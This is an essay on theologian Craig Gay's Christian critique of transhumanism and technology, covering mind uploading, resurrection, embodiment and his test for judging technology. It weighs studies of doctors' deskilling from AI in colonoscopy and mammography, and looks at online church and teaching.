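Christians who believe in a soul have a simpler answer, since the resurrected Ruth would be the same woman if she had the same soul. John Polkinghorne, a physicist and Anglican priest, could not give that answer because he thought of the soul as the pattern of information in a body, which God remembers and will embody again. This is uncomfortably close to Kurzweil's view. A good God would presumably never make two Ruths, but that does not explain why the one God makes is the woman who died. To use the copy problem against uploading, Gay has to believe that God preserves something more than a pattern.

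Research on embodied cognition, the study of how the body helps people think, also supports him up to a point. In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), George Lakoff and Mark Johnson showed how much ordinary language draws on physical experience. People call affection warm, as a parent's embrace is warm, and say prices rise, as water rises in a glass. Theologians who use this research suspect that an upload would gradually lose some of the shared experience through which people understand one another, and that its worship would change too.

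Some of the experimental evidence in this field has failed to replicate. In 2008 Lawrence Williams and John Bargh reported that people who had briefly held a hot cup of coffee judged a stranger to be warmer in character, but in 2019 Christopher Chabris and colleagues repeated the experiment with more people and found no such effect. Ruth's copy would also remember having a body, much as people who go deaf in adulthood usually keep speaking. Kurzweil himself thinks an uploaded mind would need some kind of body. Andy Clark, a philosopher who helped establish the field, stresses how easily people absorb tools and artificial limbs into their sense of self. The research gives good reason to doubt that a human mind could function without any body, but much weaker reason to think that the body must be human.

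### Who raises the dead

Villegas argues that the real conflict between Christianity and transhumanism is over supernaturalism, meaning how far God intervenes in history and directs it. Most transhumanists expect no help from God, so they think people must defeat death themselves. The nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox philosopher Nikolai Fedorov is an example of why this matters. He taught that humanity's common task was to use science to bring back everyone who had ever lived. Because he wanted the dead to have bodies, he could have accepted every step of Gay's argument and still tried to resurrect them through science.

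Some Christians today are open to a similar idea. In *But I Still Love Technology…*, Cootsona quotes a suggestion by Mercer and Tracy Trothen that God might resurrect people through cryonics, the freezing of human remains in the hope of reviving them. Cootsona replies that resurrection "depends solely on God's decision". That doesn't quite answer them, because God could decide to use cryonics, just as Christians believe he heals people through doctors. A better answer is that reviving a frozen patient would return them to ordinary life, as Jesus did with Lazarus, which is resuscitation rather than resurrection.

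Villegas's diagnosis explains the dispute with Fedorov better than the one with uploaders. Even if Kurzweil came to believe in God, he and Gay would still disagree about whether Ruth could leave her body behind. Villegas also thinks transhumanists can find common ground with Christian naturalists, who do not expect God to interrupt the course of nature. Gay could not join them, because his argument depends on God having raised Jesus.

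Whether God or engineers raise the dead also affects who can be raised. Villegas points out that digital reconstruction could bring back only people who had left enough data. He contrasts transhumanist hopes with those of the German theologian Jürgen Moltmann, for whom the resurrection of Christ promises justice to the victims of history. Engineers would have nothing to work from for a peasant girl who died in the Black Death and left no brain scan or diary, but Christians hope that God will raise her too.

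## What Gay's argument asks of AI and other technology in use

Nearly everyone has to decide whether to let a machine do something they used to do themselves, though few will ever have to decide about uploading. Gay told Bucher that such decisions come down to whether a technology helps people become "the kinds of people God desires us to become". In his view, people should celebrate and use technology that does this, and there is no point in using technology that doesn't. He also wants technology to enhance "ordinary embodied human engagement with each other and with the created world". Watts quotes a fuller version of this test from the end of the book, where good technology also leaves people "better attuned to the voice and will of the living God".

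### Why the alphabet passes

The alphabet passes Gay's test because he thinks it made people more capable of responsible love. It also preserved the apostles' testimony about Jesus for people born too late to meet an eyewitness. Yet Gay grants that reading and writing "pull us temporarily out of the immediacy of being". He cites the philosopher David Abram, who traces the ecological crisis partly to the alphabet because its letters stand for human sounds and no longer picture anything in nature. Gay calls this claim debatable. Evidently, a technology can take people away from their surroundings and still pass his test if they come back better able to love.

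People also lost a skill when they took up writing. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warned that letters would make people forgetful, and few readers today could recite an epic. If Gay still approves of the alphabet, losing a skill cannot be enough to condemn a machine. It also matters what the skill was for and what people gained by giving it up.

On Family Policy Matters, Gay asked whether a technology stands "a good chance" of helping people become more like Christ. That test is harder to apply in advance than in hindsight. Traders keeping accounts in the new letters had no reason to think the letters would have that effect, and Gay says the inventors could not have foreseen what followed.

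People can judge a technology better after it has been in use for some years, as Gay judges social media. He doesn't use it, partly on principle and partly because he feels too old for it, and he advises others to get off their screens as much as they can. In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks. They spent more time with friends and family and felt slightly happier, but they watched more television alone and knew less about the news. The study gives Gay's advice only modest support.

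### Medical diagnosis and lost skill

Gay's own example of a technology that fails the test is automated diagnosis. He told Bucher he was sure the systems were very good, but that it "seems tragic" to weaken ordinary physicians' ability to diagnose disease and leave everyone dependent on machinery. In 2019 he had little direct evidence that such systems weaken doctors' skills. Researchers have since looked for this effect, mainly in colonoscopy, where doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the exam.

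Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared only examinations done without it, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

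The study had no comparison group of centres without the software, so any other change that winter could be responsible. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, the centres filled the free places from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before they had it. That difference could be chance, but it may be a sign that the patients or the working conditions had changed too. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

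Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors' vigilance declined more than their skill. That is plausible, because they had 27.6 years of experience on average and three months is a short time to lose skills built over that long.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% at the start, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% after its removal,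 which was no real change from the start once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Neither group clearly lost or gained skill, but the figures are too imprecise to rule out a modest loss, and one of the inexperienced doctors did only 14 examinations in the last phase.

The two results may both be right, since the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using the software, but that would not help a hospital that plans to keep it. A three-year Japanese study of 53 doctors is more reassuring about continued use. According to its *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in examinations without the software, and weaker ones stayed about the same. However, the experience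 doctors gained over those three years could have hidden some loss of skill.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) classes the Polish result as a "signal" from a single study that does not show lasting loss. Sánchez also describes an experiment that bears on Gay's other worry, dependence. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of even very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experimenters had planted far more errors than a real system would make, so the figure does not apply to ordinary practice, but the experts still abandoned judgements they would probably have got right alone.

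Beginners may be worse off, since they might never acquire the skill. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. Although coding differs from medicine, the result is close to Gay's point that people learn by doing.

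These concerns have to be weighed against what patients gain. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the scan-reading workload by 44%. Gay's remark to Bucher is mostly about doctors, but embodied life also includes the many more years a woman may have with her family if her cancer is caught early. By Gay's own test, a hospital has good reason to use the software, as long as it also checks how well its doctors do without it. Regular practice without it may not be enough to maintain their skills, because the Polish doctors were already working without the software on many days.

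### Church and college on a screen

Gay accepts online church and teaching when people cannot meet in person, but he objects to churches staying online once they can. In December 2020 he told Family Policy Matters that his church had met on Zoom since March and that Regent College had moved all its classes online. He was grateful for this as a "stopgap", since the alternative was not to meet at all.

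He takes a similar view of online degrees. He acknowledged to Bucher that they let students take a course without moving house, but urged administrators to keep face-to-face teaching even though it costs more. He cited Borgmann's argument that people who let technology come between them end up lonely, and Turkle's that conversation is an art people learn by practising it. An experiment that William Alpert and colleagues published in 2016 supports a compromise. They randomly assigned economics students to a classroom course, an online course or a mixture of the two. The online students scored five to ten points lower in the final exam than the classroom students, while students on the mixed course did about as well as those in the classroom. Gay cares more about other things than exam marks, though, and theology students are also supposed to learn how to pray with people and visit the sick.

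The stopgap argument covers more people than Gay mentions. For people who are housebound or have weak immune systems, the alternative to online church may always be no church, as it was for Gay in 2020. A congregation that took embodiment seriously could keep the broadcast for them and also send someone to visit.

### How far to push AI

Gay made his clearest statement about AI in a short reply to Bucher, who had brought up the fears of Bill Gates, Elon Musk and others. Gay said that their caution was "consonant with Christian insight" and that it was probably unwise "to push AI out too far", because nobody can foresee the consequences.

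His reason comes from Genesis. After Adam and Eve disobey, God curses the ground, which will grow thorns and thistles, and tells Adam he will have to sweat for his food. Gay takes the curse to apply to human work in general. On his reading, even good work will have unintended consequences, and larger actions will have larger ones.

The first part of this is hard to deny, and believing it doesn't require Genesis. In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton attributed unintended consequences to ordinary causes such as ignorance and short-sightedness. The second part is only a rough rule. In 1859 an English settler released about two dozen rabbits on his Australian estate, and their descendants overran much of the continent. Unintended consequences can also be good, as Gay believes they were with the alphabet.

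The curse also settles little about policy. Around 1910, German chemists learned to make ammonia from the nitrogen in the air. The resulting fertiliser now helps to feed about half the world, but the same process supplied explosives in the First World War, and fertiliser running off fields kills fish. A Christian who held Gay's view in 1910 could have predicted that something would go wrong, but not worked out from that whether to build the factory. Gay doesn't say how far is too far, who should decide, or whether governments should license AI, pause it or make its developers pay for the harm it does. Holding back also has unintended consequences, including cancers that nobody finds. At most, his principle supports a preference for moving in small steps and keeping the power to reverse them.

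Reformed theologians speak of a cultural mandate, the command in the first chapters of Genesis to fill the earth, subdue it and tend the garden. Watts thinks Gay only hints at this mandate and could have used it to explain what technology is for. God gives this work before the curse, so the curse makes it harder without cancelling it. A Christian engineer could therefore claim the mandate as a reason both to build AI and to be careful with it. Gay may have had reasons for not relying on it, since people have long quoted the command to subdue the earth to justify the mastery he criticises. But he calls making things an essential part of being human, and the mandate would have given that claim a firmer basis in the Bible.

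Bass finds Gay concerned about what machines do to their owners, not about a robot uprising. Gay compares owning machines to owning slaves, and says mastery is "nearly as dehumanizing for the master" as slavery is for the slave. In a 2020 interview with Mars Hill Audio, he also asked why people should have to adapt to technology when it could adapt to them.

Gay appears to have made no public statement about AI since 2020. Regent College's *Christians In A Technological Age With Craig Gay*, an undated podcast episode, is billed as a discussion of iPhones, Amazon, Netflix and YouTube. His view of chatbots can therefore only be inferred, and the book is of limited help for the reason Wu gave in Reading Religion. Wu did credit Gay with widening a debate that often gets stuck on a few AI controversies.

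The most useful rule for chatbots is one that Watts quotes from the book's last chapter, that people cannot achieve personal ends "through exclusively impersonal means". If a man has a chatbot write to his widowed sister and sends the letter unread, he has left himself out of something that was supposed to come from him. If the same chatbot translates for two neighbours who share no language, it lets them talk to each other. Gay's rule separates these two uses, but his contrast between tools and automatic machines does not, because both uses are automatic.

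### Bread, wine and daily habits

Gay calls on Christians to repent of the belief that people can define themselves and that nature is raw material. He refuses to treat technology as a problem to fix, because he sees looking for a fix as part of the technological worldview. He recommends practices that bring Christians back to their bodies and to one another, above all the Eucharist.

Here Gay borrows from Borgmann, who contrasted central heating, which supplies warmth without anyone's effort, with a hearth, where people have to chop wood and light the fire before the family gathers round it. Borgmann called things like the hearth focal because they bring people together and require something of them. The Eucharist does this too. Christians have to come to a particular place, stand beside people they may not like, and eat and drink, and no machine can do it for them. Machines can still do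 much of the preparation. One company in Rhode Island has long baked most of the communion wafers in the United States on automated equipment. This is probably acceptable by Gay's test, since the baking doesn't replace any of the meeting or the eating.

Bass doubts that taking communion once a week or once a month will do much to curb people's appetite for mastery, and notes that Gay admits this about himself in his personal conclusion. Bass wants daily disciplines, such as keeping the Sabbath, solitude and living in close community, which the writer Michael Sacasas calls "digital asceticism". Sacasas told Wayfare's *what are people for* that reading Gay's 1998 book first got him interested in technology.

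The criticism is fair about the Eucharist but a little hard on Gay. Loren Wilkinson, a colleague at Regent College, says in an endorsement on the publisher's page that the book ends with a detailed survey of practices, from how people eat to how they worship. Gay also recommended technology fasting to Bucher, because people don't realise how addicted they are until they go without their devices for a while. He took the idea from Crouch's *The Tech-Wise Family*. A family can practise this every evening by putting its phones in a drawer at dinner, without first settling any question about AI.
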